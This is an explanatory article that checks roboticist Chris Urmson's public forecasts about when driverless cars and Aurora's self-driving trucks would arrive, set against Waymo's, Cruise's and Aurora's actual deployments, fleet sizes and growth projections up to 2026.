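# Chris Urmson's forecasts of when self-driving cars and trucks would arrive, and how they turned out

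## Who is Chris Urmson, and how can a forecast of driverless vehicles be checked?

Chris Urmson is a Canadian roboticist who led Google's self-driving car project, the forerunner of the robotaxi company Waymo, and later co-founded Aurora Innovation, which hauls freight in self-driving trucks. Since 2015 he has publicly forecast when driverless vehicles would arrive. His forecasts are worth checking because few people have followed the technology so closely for so long. They are hard to check because "arrive" can mean one trip on a quiet street or a vehicle on every road, and because Urmson spoke sometimes as an engineer and sometimes as the head of a company that needed investors.

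### What Urmson knew, and what he stood to gain

Urmson's first evidence came from the robot vehicle races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran in the 2000s. He was technical director of Carnegie Mellon University's team. In November 2007 the team's Chevrolet Tahoe, "Boss", won the Urban Challenge, according to Axios' *Hunkering down for the AV race*.

The contest covered only a small part of what drivers do. On the *Chris Urmson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Urmson recalled that the car had to track other vehicles more than 100 metres away and guess which way they would turn. But it had to work for only 60 miles, on an air base, with a map that DARPA supplied. There were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and barriers kept people away from the robots. He said a commercial vehicle should manage half a million miles. The win showed that a car could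 handle traffic without a driver, but it was little help in predicting how long the remaining work would take.

Urmson joined Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and became its director in 2013, according to Digital Trends' *Google's Self-Driving Car CTO is Leaving the Company*. In March 2016 he reported to a US Senate committee that the project had 56 vehicles, 1.4 million miles in self-driving mode and 17 minor crashes in seven years (Urmson, 2016, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google*). Test drivers still rode in every car. So during his Google years he had better data than almost anyone on how such cars behaved under supervision, but much less on how they would perform without it. He was also an advocate for the cars. At the same hearing he asked Congress for a faster way to approve cars that did not fit the existing safety standards, a request that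 would have made little sense if the cars had been decades away.

Urmson left Google in August 2016. Fortune's *Google Loses A Top Self-Driving Car Executive* (2016) reported that Google had by then hired John Krafcik, formerly of Hyundai, as the project's chief executive and made Urmson chief technical officer. In January 2017 Urmson started Aurora with Sterling Anderson, who had worked on Tesla's Autopilot, and Drew Bagnell, who had worked on Uber's self-driving cars. Aurora planned to supply self-driving technology to carmakers, and Fortune (2017) noted that this put it in direct competition with Waymo. Urmson's own success now depended on the technology arriving and on Aurora surviving until then.

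Aurora first planned to operate in cities. Urmson told Axios that shared robotaxis would come first and that long-haul trucking was not a safe or smart place to begin. He explained on the podcast that a loaded truck at 70 miles an hour carries enormous energy, and that engineers learn more slowly from hard situations on a freeway because they come up less often there. Aurora later made trucks its first commercial product, so his broad forecasts mostly concern cars, while the dates he gave as chief executive mostly concern trucks. Success with one does not establish whether a forecast about the other was right.

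Aurora listed on the stock market in November 2021, and people could then buy or sell its shares on the strength of a launch date. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reports that the company lost $208 million in three months and raised $483 million by selling new shares. A company in that position has a reason to name an early date, but also a reason to be careful, since it will have to face the same investors if the date slips.

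### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Driver assistance means features that steer or brake while a human driver stays responsible. A driverless vehicle drives itself, with no human responsible for taking over. Many people expected driver assistance to develop into driverless vehicles one feature at a time. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, Urmson compared that to expecting that if he practiced jumping hard enough, he would one day be able to fly.

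Urmson's first reason was that drivers become less reliable as the self-driving system gets better. He concluded this from a 2013 trial in which Google lent self-driving cars to 100 employees from outside the project, trained them for two hours and told them to keep watching the road. One man noticed that his phone was low on power, turned round to get a laptop and then a cable out of his bag, and plugged the phone in while the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour. In his Senate testimony, Urmson also cited a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute finding that drivers of partly self-driving cars took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about three-tenths of a mile in that time.

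Urmson also argued that a driver-assistance system has to get far fewer decisions right than a self-driving system. American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, he said, and an assistance system has to get only those moments right. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 a mile, which comes to 100 million decisions for each time the assistance system has to act. That figure is better as an illustration than as a measure of difficulty, because most of those decisions are easy and the car can often correct a poor one a tenth of a second later.

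He also said that assistance systems and self-driving cars handle uncertainty differently. If a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, an assistance system has to do nothing, because drivers will not put up with a car that brakes for no visible reason. A self-driving car can slow down and check again.

On the podcast, Urmson also argued that an emergency brake that detects half of the cars a driver fails to notice would save many lives, so the sensible next step for its maker is to make it cheaper and fit it to more cars. Making it cheaper doesn't help it detect the other half, so engineers improving an emergency brake have different priorities from those building a driverless car.

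Not everyone accepted this. The host of the 2015 talk named Tesla as a company taking the driver-assistance route. Nadine Sarter, who studies how people work with automation, told 99% Invisible, a design podcast, that she would keep a driver in the car who can step in. Urmson's argument from cost is also a claim about what companies will choose, and a company can choose otherwise. For checking a forecast, though, only the distinction between driver assistance and driverless operation matters, so cars with driver assistance don't count as driverless, however many there are.

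The person on board complicates that count. A safety driver sits at the controls of a test vehicle and must take over when needed. Aurora calls this person a "vehicle operator", whose job, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), is to monitor the system at all times. An observer also rides in the truck, but Aurora does not expect that person to drive, and it counts the truck as driverless. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), reported that Aurora's first generation of driverless trucks carried observers and that the second can run without them, although the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had yet to approve this. A driverless truck may therefore have someone on board, and news reports can miss this distinction. In October 2024 ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* described the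 coming service as freight "without humans on board", whereas Aurora had promised driverless trucks in its letter to shareholders.

### Why a safety case makes the launch date uncertain

Aurora uses a safety case to decide whether a truck may run without an operator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a given route and set of conditions. Some risk will remain even when a vehicle is acceptably safe. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) traces the method to aviation, rail and medical devices. Waymo also works on safety cases, and Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues propose a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim in *Assessing a Safety Case*.

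The argument starts from one broad claim, that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Nobody can test that directly, so Aurora divides it into five sub-claims:

- the vehicle is safe when everything works;
- it is safe when something breaks;
- the company finds and fixes anomalies;
- the vehicle can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events;
- the organisation itself deserves trust.

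Each of these claims is divided into smaller ones until they are narrow enough to prove. One of the narrow claims Aurora published in August 2021 is that it measures and uses its safety indicators. The evidence for a claim may be test results, peer reviews or audits.

Removing the operator adds a lot of work. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 safety claims for driving with an operator, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. If a sensor fails with an operator in the cab, for example, the company can argue that a trained person will take the wheel and stop. Without an operator, it has to show that the truck can respond safely by itself.

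A team gathers the evidence for each claim, and Aurora then assesses whether it is good enough. Once the safety case is complete, a Safety Review Board can approve, restrict or postpone the operation. The board consists of Aurora's own senior leaders and executives, so a "complete" safety case is the company's judgement of itself, not a regulator's licence.

In a signed letter in the 2022 self-assessment, Urmson pledged that Aurora would not launch its trucking product until the safety case for its first driverless operations was complete. Aurora could not then guarantee a launch date without risking breaking that pledge, so any date it gave was an estimate of when the safety case would be complete. A failed test may send engineers back to the software and then to another round of testing. The share of the case already finished is a limited guide to the launch date, because the last few claims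 can be the slowest. When Aurora moved its launch to April 2025, it listed the remaining work, which included some rarer kinds of road construction and claims about backup systems. Its rival Kodiak was in a similar position in September 2026, with a safety case 93% complete and a launch planned by the end of the year, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported.

Aurora does control the scope of a launch. A safety case covers a specific route and conditions, so a company short of time can leave out bad weather or start with a single truck. The launch can then happen on time but be much smaller than the audience expected.

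### Goals, forecasts and company targets

A goal is a statement of what a team is trying to achieve by a certain date, with no estimate of how likely it is to succeed. Urmson stated a goal in 2015 when he said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence. Moments earlier, he had said that the timing was "hard to say". It is fair to ask whether the team met this goal, but a miss would not prove that he misjudged the odds, because he gave none.

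A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen by a date. A competitor's work can make it come true, so it should be compared with the whole industry's progress. How sure the speaker sounded also matters. Some predictions cannot be scored on timing. For example, Urmson told Axios that robotaxi fleets would come before privately owned self-driving cars, but he gave no date. When a forecast reaches decades ahead, for most of that time one can say only whether events are ahead of it or behind.

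Company targets are the launch dates and fleet sizes that a company gives its investors and customers. They should be judged most strictly, because the company controls part of the outcome and gains from being believed. In October 2024, for example, Aurora told shareholders in a letter to expect up to ten driverless trucks at launch, starting with one. It added that statements of this kind are "neither promises nor guarantees". That is standard legal wording for a listed company, and a missed target still counts as missed. The first date also has to stay on the record after the company announces a new one, because otherwise a company could avoid ever missing a target by moving the date in time.

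### Five questions and four thresholds

Five questions make any of these statements checkable:

- What event did Urmson describe?
- By what date?
- Where: on one route, in one city, or across a country?
- How many vehicles?
- Who is on board: a safety driver, an observer, passengers or nobody?

Urmson seldom answered all five questions at once. Where he left one open, anyone checking the forecast should say so and see whether a generous reading gives a different result from a strict one.

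The event causes the most trouble because people use "arrival" for four different thresholds. The lowest is a first driverless trip, made by one vehicle with nobody responsible for taking over. Urmson set a higher threshold. On the podcast, he said things become serious when a driverless vehicle runs on public roads more or less continuously without a safety driver. He called this the "0 to 1 threshold" and treated scale as a separate, later job.

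A service counts as a first paid service only if a customer pays for a trip that the vehicle makes without a safety driver. Between September 2021 and October 2024, Aurora delivered more than 8,200 loads for its pilot customers, over 2.2 million miles, but these deliveries do not count because vehicle operators supervised them.

In 2019, Urmson used the phrase "small-scale deployment" to mean a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles in service. They could all be in a handful of cities, so most people in the country might never see one.

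The last threshold is self-driving vehicles being everywhere, and there is no agreed number for that. Urmson compared the technology at its best to a light switch, which people think about only when it fails. A share of traffic is easier to check. The consultancy McKinsey projected that self-driving trucks would make up 13% of heavy trucks on US roads in 2035, a figure Aurora passed on to its shareholders. That would be a very large industry, but about seven in every eight heavy trucks would still have a human driver.

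## Did driverless cars arrive before Urmson's son could drive?

Driverless cars did not arrive in time, except for a few hundred invited riders in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Urmson's eldest son reached driving age in the autumn of 2019, about a year before Waymo let the general public there ride without a safety driver. How wrong Urmson was depends on what he had said, and many news reports stated his forecast more boldly than he had.

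### What Urmson said in 2015

At the end of his TED talk in March 2015, Urmson said the problem was so complicated that it was hard to say how soon Google could bring out its self-driving technology. He then introduced his two sons, the elder of whom was 11 and would be able to get his driver's license in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," he said, and the audience laughed.

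Reports differ on what Urmson's son was supposed to avoid. Urmson said "license", but BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) described the son as "due to take his driving test", and *Google Executive Wants Self-Driving Cars To Be Standard Within 5 Years* (2015), a news story that relied on the BBC, inserted "driver's test" into its quotation of Urmson. Urmson was speaking only of his own son. Fox 13's *UC engineer* attributes a broader prediction, that children born today will never have to drive, to Henrik Christensen, a robotics researcher in San Diego.

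Four and a half years after the talk was September 2019. Details Urmson later gave about his son's age suggest that the boy turned sixteen, and could get a California licence, around November 2019. The result is the same for either date.

Google, too, treated the remark as a goal rather than a forecast. Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) called the remark his "self-professed motivation". Waymo's *Top 5 questions about self driving cars in Austin* (2015), which the project posted that August, before it took that name, called the remark Urmson's goal right after explaining that the project had no specific timelines to share.

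### How a goal became a forecast for 2020

The BBC reported that Urmson wanted the technology to be "standard on roads within five years", but left out his warning that the timing was hard to say. ITPro went further with its headline, *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*, which stated the forecast as fact, although the article added "if the department's director has any say in the matter". Business Insider's *Google is on track to see its self-driving cars on the road* (2015) also went further, saying he hoped the cars would be "widely available on the mainstream market". Urmson used none of these words in the talk. He didn't mention 2020 either, though four and a half years from March 2015 is close to it.

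This version was still around years later, when the roboticist Brooks wrote about executives who had retreated from their predictions. He quoted a journalist who said Urmson once hoped driverless cars would be "so plentiful by 2020" that his son wouldn't need a licence.

But the press had a basis for the date. Two months before the talk, Reuters' *Google partners with auto suppliers on self-driving car* (2015) reported that Google was trying to bring self-driving cars to market by 2020, and that Urmson expected the first fully autonomous vehicles to be ready for production within five years. At least as Reuters paraphrased him, he was making a forecast. He also told Reuters that his colleagues saw no particular regulatory hurdles. Elon Musk of Tesla, however, thought unclear federal rules could delay the cars until 2022 or 2023.

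Urmson then kept repeating the remark about his son, sometimes in stronger terms. In Austin that August, he said Google hoped to have the cars commercially available within four years, with people throughout the US regularly riding in them (Lorek, 2015). He called this a goal too, and said Google would not sacrifice safety to reach it. In October a reporter asked when people would be able to buy such a car, and he said his goal was for his son not to need a licence. Levin (2015), in *Google's self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, took that to mean four years, which is a fair reading because the question was about dates. By the May 2016 issue of Consumer Reports he was adding "and we believe that", which brought the stated goal close to a forecast.

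So the press is to blame for "standard" and "mainstream". The idea that Google expected to have a product around 2020 came from Urmson.

### What was on the road in September 2019

Waymo had by then run a commercial service near Phoenix for nine months. When it launched Waymo One in December 2018, Waymo (2018) offered it first to "hundreds of early riders" who were already using its cars in a trial, and said its trained drivers would initially supervise the vehicles. The service ran day and night in Chandler, Tempe, Mesa and Gilbert, with a safety driver on every ride, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Rolls Out First Phase of Commercial Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (2018). A former member of the Google team wrote in Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018) that the launch was a huge milestone but also "quite a step down from what was anticipated", and wasn't sure the service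 differed much from the earlier trial.

In the summer of 2019, just before the deadline, Waymo began carrying a select group of a few hundred customers without safety drivers, under agreements that barred the riders from discussing the trips in public (Bloomberg News, *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona*, 2020). The best indication of how many rides were driverless is a figure from the following year. NDTV (2020) put the share at between 5 and 10 percent of the service's rides in 2020 up to the October opening. At least nine rides in ten therefore still had a safety driver, and there is no reason to think that share was lower in September 2019, when the driverless rides had just begun.

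The general public could not hail a driverless car until 8 October 2020. The cars had no human driver, either inside or remote, according to Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020). Waymo opened the service to existing Waymo One members first and to new users over the following weeks. Newser's *Waymo Launches Fully Driverless Ride Service* (2020) put the service area at 50 square miles, which is about the size of San Francisco.

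The goal Urmson set in his remark was therefore not met. It was harder than it sounds, because a teenager can do without a licence only if the cars go wherever and whenever he needs them to. A service limited to a few suburbs of one city could be enough only for teenagers who lived there. It may have come close for a handful of families, since Waymo (2018) said that early riders had used its cars to commute to high school. But those riders needed an invitation, and in most cases a paid driver still sat at the wheel. Urmson was not solely responsible for the missed goal, as he left Google 17 months after the talk and had no control over the project for the remaining three years.

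The forecast did much worse as the press understood it. Driverless cars that served a few hundred riders in one metropolitan area were not standard, mainstream or widely available. ITPro's headline was true only because it was so loosely worded, since Google's test cars were already on the roads when ITPro published it.

The forecasts he made in January 2015 did better. The one Reuters reported, "to market by 2020", was half right. Nobody could buy a driverless car, but a driverless ride service opened to the public in one place less than three months before the end of 2020. If the deadline was January 2020, only invited riders had the service by then. Claims Journal (2015) reported that Urmson also told reporters that month that he expected real people to be using the cars on public roads in two to five years, still as test vehicles, and that he refused to give a date for mass use. This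 forecast came true. Waymo first invited members of the public to ride in April 2017, and some were riding with nobody in the driver's seat by the summer of 2019, a few months before the five years were up.

### "A bit of both"

In March 2016 Urmson spoke at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and culture festival in Austin. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) quoted him as saying that anyone who read the papers would find self-driving cars were maybe three years away, or maybe thirty, and that "honestly, it's a bit of both".

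He meant that the cars would arrive at different times in different places, and that only the luckiest people would get them in three years. Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* gives his reasoning. The largest obstacle was technical, because the cars still had to handle an endless variety of situations and predict what other road users would do. Both are easier on simple roads in good weather. Two of Google's test cities, Mountain View and Austin, had no snow and little rain. The third, Kirkland, Washington, had plenty of bad weather, and snow made it harder for the cars to use their digital maps. Google would therefore start where conditions were easy and move to harder places once it had confidence in the cars.

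That puts the early end at March 2019. Waymo One was then three months old, and Automotive Fleet had reported safety drivers on all its rides. However, TaaS News' *Waymo begins offering autonomous ride-hailing services in Arizona* (2018) reported in December that some early riders were already getting fully driverless rides, whereas Bloomberg News dated them from summer 2019. Waymo may have given a few trial rides first and begun regular ones later, but neither report confirms this.

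If Bloomberg's date is right, invited riders got driverless rides a few months after Urmson's three years were up, and the public got them 19 months after. If TaaS News is right, a few people had driverless rides in time. Urmson was right about the kind of place where the rides would start, since Waymo began in the sunny, wide-open suburbs of a desert city.

Lee Gomes, a journalist sceptical of self-driving cars, saw the talk as a change of forecast rather than a clarification. He wrote in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that Urmson had "for the first time told a different story" about both when the cars would arrive and what the first ones could do (quoted in the blog exde601e, 2016). Gomes pointed out that thirty years was much longer than Google had ever indicated, and that the first cars might work only in certain places and weather. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Tech On Parade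 in San Francisco* later credited Gomes with breaking the story that Google no longer predicted fully autonomous cars within five years, and gave the new range as "five to 30" years.

Gomes was right about the change in scope. Seven months earlier, Urmson had spoken in Austin of people throughout the US riding regularly within four years, a hope that is hard to reconcile with some of them waiting thirty years. But he had not pushed back the near date. Three years from March 2016 is slightly earlier than the deadline he set at TED, and IEEE Spectrum's "five" was not the number he used. He also had not previously promised mass use by a given date, and had declined to do so in January 2015. It is fairer to say that he had split one date into two, and that the second was much later than most listeners had assumed.

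The blogger who quoted Gomes doubted that a staged release could work at all, asking whether owners would need a second car for rainy days and what would happen to someone caught by a storm halfway through a trip. Both are good objections to selling such a car. The first has less force against a ride service, whose operator can keep its cars off the road in bad weather while customers travel some other way, but a storm during a trip is a problem for either. Google had already suggested in its 2015 interview with Urmson that sharing might suit the cars better than ownership, and Waymo began that way.

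Urmson's range of three to thirty years covers almost any arrival date, but his forecast can be partly tested because he gave separate estimates for different places. He said the easiest places would have the cars in about three years and the hardest in about thirty. The early half failed narrowly on the strict reading above, and it would have failed badly if no city had had a driverless service by, say, 2025. His claim about the order would have failed if the first service had opened somewhere snowy. Still, he did not commit himself firmly. He borrowed both numbers from the newspapers, put a "maybe" in front of each, and did not say how many people or places would count. The late half can't be checked until 2046.

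### What Urmson said about it later

When Urmson returned to SXSW in 2019, by then as Aurora's chief executive, a PCMag interviewer reminded him of his 2015 remark and asked about all the predictions of driverless fleets by 2020. "I think none of us really understood just how hard this problem was," he replied, in an interview reposted by Self Driving Cars 360. He said his son would be 15 and a half in about two months and could then get a learner's permit, "so obviously we're not quite there". At a conference in Pittsburgh, he called the thought of that permit "absolutely terrifying", according to TribLive.

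Urmson admitted this plainly, but his account was more favourable to him than the record in two ways. He remembered saying that he would "like" his son not to need a licence, when he had said he was "committed" to it. He also said that many of the people now walking back their timelines had limited experience and were "kind of guessing". That can't explain his own miss, because in 2015 hardly anyone had more experience than he did. In the same interview he made a new forecast of small-scale deployments within five years.

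## How have the forecasts of five years for the first fleets and 30 to 50 years for the rest held up?

The five-year forecast for the first fleets came true on time. By spring 2024 Waymo had several hundred driverless cars carrying paying passengers in three American metropolitan areas, which fits the "few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" Urmson had predicted. None of them belonged to Aurora. The forecast of 30 to 50 years for the rest cannot be tested until 2049 at the earliest, but it is plausible, mainly because Americans replace their cars slowly.

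### What Urmson said between 2017 and 2020

Urmson gave an early version of the forecast on the podcast Recode Decode in September 2017, eight months after he started Aurora. Recode (2017) summarised his prediction as fleets of self-driving cars on some roads within five years, but no complete takeover for at least 30. The summary gives no fleet size. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon, apparently in the same year, he expected people in some neighbourhoods to be able to call a driverless car within five years, except in "incredibly challenging weather", according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive*. He thought a large portion of transport would become automated over the following 20 years.

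In April 2019, Urmson said on The Vergecast that driverless cars could happen. He forecast "small-scale deployments in the next five years" and then a phase-in over 30 to 50 years, according to The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*.

That June, April Glaser interviewed him for a Slate podcast, What Next: TBD's *How Driverless Cars Will Actually Work* (2019). He said the first stage, small-scale deployment, would be "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles", in a passage of Slate's article that Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really* reproduces. He said this stage was meant to prove that the technology worked, find out how customers wanted to use it, and convince society that the vehicles were safe enough to trust. Slate also reported his forecast that Americans would start seeing the vehicles in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten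 years, and that they would be everywhere in 30 to 50.

In July 2019 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Urmson when self-driving vehicles would be deployed on a large scale, on the order of 10,000 vehicles. Urmson said within ten years, and that he was "pretty confident". At an online panel in June 2020 he gave a range too wide to be much of a forecast, saying the technology would become ubiquitous "in the next 10, 20, 50 years", according to Aurora's *What we learned when our CEO Chris Urmson and Zoox’s Mark Rosekind* (2020).

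A commenter on the Slashdot post complained that experts had been saying "five years out" since 2012. The complaint partly fits Urmson, who gave Reuters a five-year forecast in January 2015 and was still saying five years in 2017 and 2019. But he forecast a different event each time, each with its own deadline, so the forecasts can still be checked.

### Were there fleets by September 2022?

Small driverless fleets did exist by 2022. Waymo had been carrying the general public without safety drivers in the Phoenix suburbs since October 2020. In June 2022 Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, won permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, with up to 30 cars, at night and only in part of the city. In August 2022 the Chinese technology company Baidu received permits to sell driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, starting with five cars in each.

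As Recode summarized it, Urmson's forecast required only "fleets" on "some roads", and it was met. Thirty cars working at night are arguably barely a fleet, but Urmson hadn't said how many cars there would be, so the forecast committed him to little. The lecture's forecast was slightly clearer. It was that people in some communities would be able to call a car and have it take them where they wanted to go, which people in Chandler, Arizona, could do. Chunka Mui, who wrote up the lecture for Insurance Thought Leadership, had guessed that Phoenix would be among the first places.

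### Were there a few hundred by spring 2024?

This forecast was harder to meet because the starting point was so low. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, only 50 to 200 of them without a safety driver, according to *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020). By May 2024 it was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The size of its fleet can be estimated from its software recalls, which covered 444 cars in February 2024 and 672 in June. Waymo alone therefore met the forecast, towards the bottom of Urmson's range.

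Cruise had also met the five-year forecast, for a few months. In the summer of 2023 it was running about 300 driverless cars in San Francisco at night and about 100 by day. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

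Urmson's forecast for the first stage covered public trust as well as the number of cars. Six months before his deadline, California shut down one of the two large American services over safety. The part about convincing society was therefore only half fulfilled in spring 2024. Waymo's customers and regulators had accepted its cars, but it was much less clear whether the public trusted driverless cars in general.

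Urmson's forecast was about the United States, but the Chinese services are consistent with it. Baidu reported about 826,000 rides in the first quarter of 2024, some of them with safety staff on board. The "handful of cities" was the weakest part of the forecast in 2024, since three metropolitan areas are barely a handful. However, Slate gave that part five to ten years, and by 2026 Waymo was operating in clearly more than a handful of cities.

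Aurora contributed nothing to these totals. In December 2019, in *MEET Chris*, Urmson (2019) was still looking forward to the day when "we can safely pull the driver completely out of one of our vehicles". About a year later, at an event recorded in WIRED's *Our Future on the Go, with AI Behind the Wheel* (2021), he explained why Aurora would start with trucks, although he had told Fridman that cities were the better place to begin. He said passengers are picky and get annoyed if the car waits too long to turn left across traffic and frightened if it takes a small gap, whereas with cargo, "the toilet paper doesn't care". His forecast was about the whole industry, so it still came true for cars through the work of his old team at Google and, for a time, Cruise.

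### How other executives' dates turned out

Several executives had named much earlier dates, and Quartz (2019) judged that none of the following were on schedule:

- Elon Musk of Tesla promised in 2016 that a car would drive "hands-free" from New York to Los Angeles within a year.
- Carlos Ghosn, who led Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi, promised self-driving cars by the end of the decade.
- John Zimmer, a founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides as early as 2021.
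- Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, said in 2017 that cars with no steering wheel or pedals would be on the streets by 2021, within a predefined area.

Fields's forecast was the closest to Urmson's that year, because it was also limited to certain places. Waymo's service in Phoenix would have proved Fields right if he had been forecasting for the whole industry and had not said the cars would lack a steering wheel. But Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching such a service. Zimmer's forecast missed by much more, since he had predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of a large company's rides at a time when Urmson expected them in a few neighbourhoods.

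The comparison slightly favors Urmson. Fields and Zimmer gave dates for their own companies' products, which they could miss even if the industry succeeded. Urmson's forecasts in 2017 and 2019 were about what anyone might do. By 2019 he had also seen early targets missed, including the one he set himself in 2015. Cautious forecasts were becoming common. In July 2020, Leonard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected driverless vehicles to be limited to certain regions and climates for at least another decade.

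### How far the fleets had grown by late 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo comes close to these targets, Urmson's forecast of 10,000 vehicles by July 2029 will come true early. Even if it misses them, the fleet needs to grow only two and a half times in a little under three years to meet the forecast, and it grew about sixfold between June 2024 and October 2026.

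The service had also spread to 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and its cars had driven over 300 million autonomous miles by October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). These figures leave out China, where Baidu alone reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

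Roughly seven in ten of the cars Bloomberg counted were still in three areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for September 2026 of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Service in Denver, which has snowy winters, had only just started, with a few dozen cars. This matches the order Urmson gave in 2017, in which places with difficult weather came late.

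Waymo's growth shows signs of slowing in California, where it is best established. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026, a record and 50 percent more than a year earlier. But that was only about 8 percent above the April peak, and rides over the whole quarter fell 3 percent from the previous quarter. This may be partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars' total mileage rose 18 percent in the same quarter, and nearly half of all miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare new areas.

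Growth is also expensive. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports. The division contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is not public. Waymo has been able to keep expanding because investors put in $16 billion in February and lenders provided another $5 billion in October. Because it depends on outside money, its fleet could stop growing for reasons unrelated to the technology.

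### Could driverless vehicles be everywhere between 2049 and 2069?

How long a self-driving fleet would take to match the number of vehicles registered in the United States, about 290 million, depends on how often it doubles. Neither Urmson nor Waymo has published the following calculation, which is only a rough check using round numbers. A fleet of 4,000 would have to double about 16.1 times, which takes about 16 years at one doubling a year and about 32 at one every two years. Starting with 3,000 vehicles instead makes little difference, since the 16.6 doublings required would add about six months at the faster pace and about a year at the slower.

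Both growth rates are realistic for now. Waymo's fleet doubled about every 11 months between June 2024 and October 2026. Its rides in California are growing by 50 percent a year, which means they double about every 20 months.

Neither can last to the end, however. If the fleet doubled every year, it would have to add 145 million vehicles in the final year, and Americans buy only about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. Even if every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow, replacing all 290 million would take 18 years. A better estimate would have the fleet double every year until it is adding 16 million vehicles a year, and then keep adding that many each year.

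| Assumption | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 290 million vehicles, no limit on sales | 16 years (2043) | 32 years (2059) |
| 290 million vehicles, at most 16 million added a year | 29 years (2056) | 42 years (2069) |
| 58 million shared vehicles, at most 16 million added a year | 15 years (2041) | 28 years (2054) |

With the limit on sales, both dates fall inside Urmson's window, though the second barely does. They are probably too early, because the calculation assumes that no driverless vehicle wears out and that nobody buys an ordinary car once the limit is reached. But a full takeover is the most demanding reading of his words. Slate wrote "everywhere", which could mean that people in any town can get a ride. If two million vehicles were enough for that, the fleet would need only nine more doublings and would reach that size between about 2036 and 2045,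 so Urmson would have been too pessimistic.

The calculation offers less support for his earliest dates. If Waymo has 20,000 vehicles at the end of 2027 and doubles its fleet every year after that, it would have only about 110,000 by June 2030, ten years after Urmson spoke of the technology becoming ubiquitous in "10, 20, 50 years". In 2017 he expected a large portion of transport to be automated by about 2042, which is possible only if the fleet keeps doubling every year until the late 2030s.

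The last row of the table assumes that one shared vehicle can replace several private ones, which is the main argument that change could come faster. Aicha Evans, who then ran the robotaxi company Zoox, argued this at the event recorded by WIRED, saying that private cars sit parked about 96 percent of the time. Urmson told Slate that shared vehicles were the likelier future in city centres. If each one replaced five private cars, 58 million would do the work of 290 million. This saves only 2.3 doublings, but the limit on sales would cause much less delay, so the date comes forward by about 14 years at either pace.

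There are good reasons to doubt a figure as high as five. Many people want a car at the same hours of the morning and evening, so the fleet has to be large enough for the busiest hour, however long the average car sits parked. Shared cars also drive empty between passengers, as Waymo's do in California. Leonard and colleagues add that people keep pushchairs, golf clubs and children's sports equipment in their own cars, and passengers strongly dislike sharing a taxi with strangers. They cite modelling in which a mature robotaxi service takes only 6 to 16 percent of all trips in a city, depending on the city's layout and public transport. If robotaxis level off at that share, driverless vehicles can take over only when private owners buy them too, and most will not do so until their current car wears out.

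## Did Aurora launch its driverless trucks on time, and has the fleet grown as promised?

Aurora launched its driverless trucks in April 2025, about 16 months after the first date it gave investors and four months after the second, but in time to meet the third. Within three weeks, a person was back in the driver's seat, and Aurora did not launch trucks without one again until July 2026. The fleet has also grown more slowly than promised. Aurora first expected "tens" of driverless trucks by the end of 2025, then lowered its forecast to ten. In late July 2026 it had 25 trucks in operation and was still promising 200 by the end of the year.

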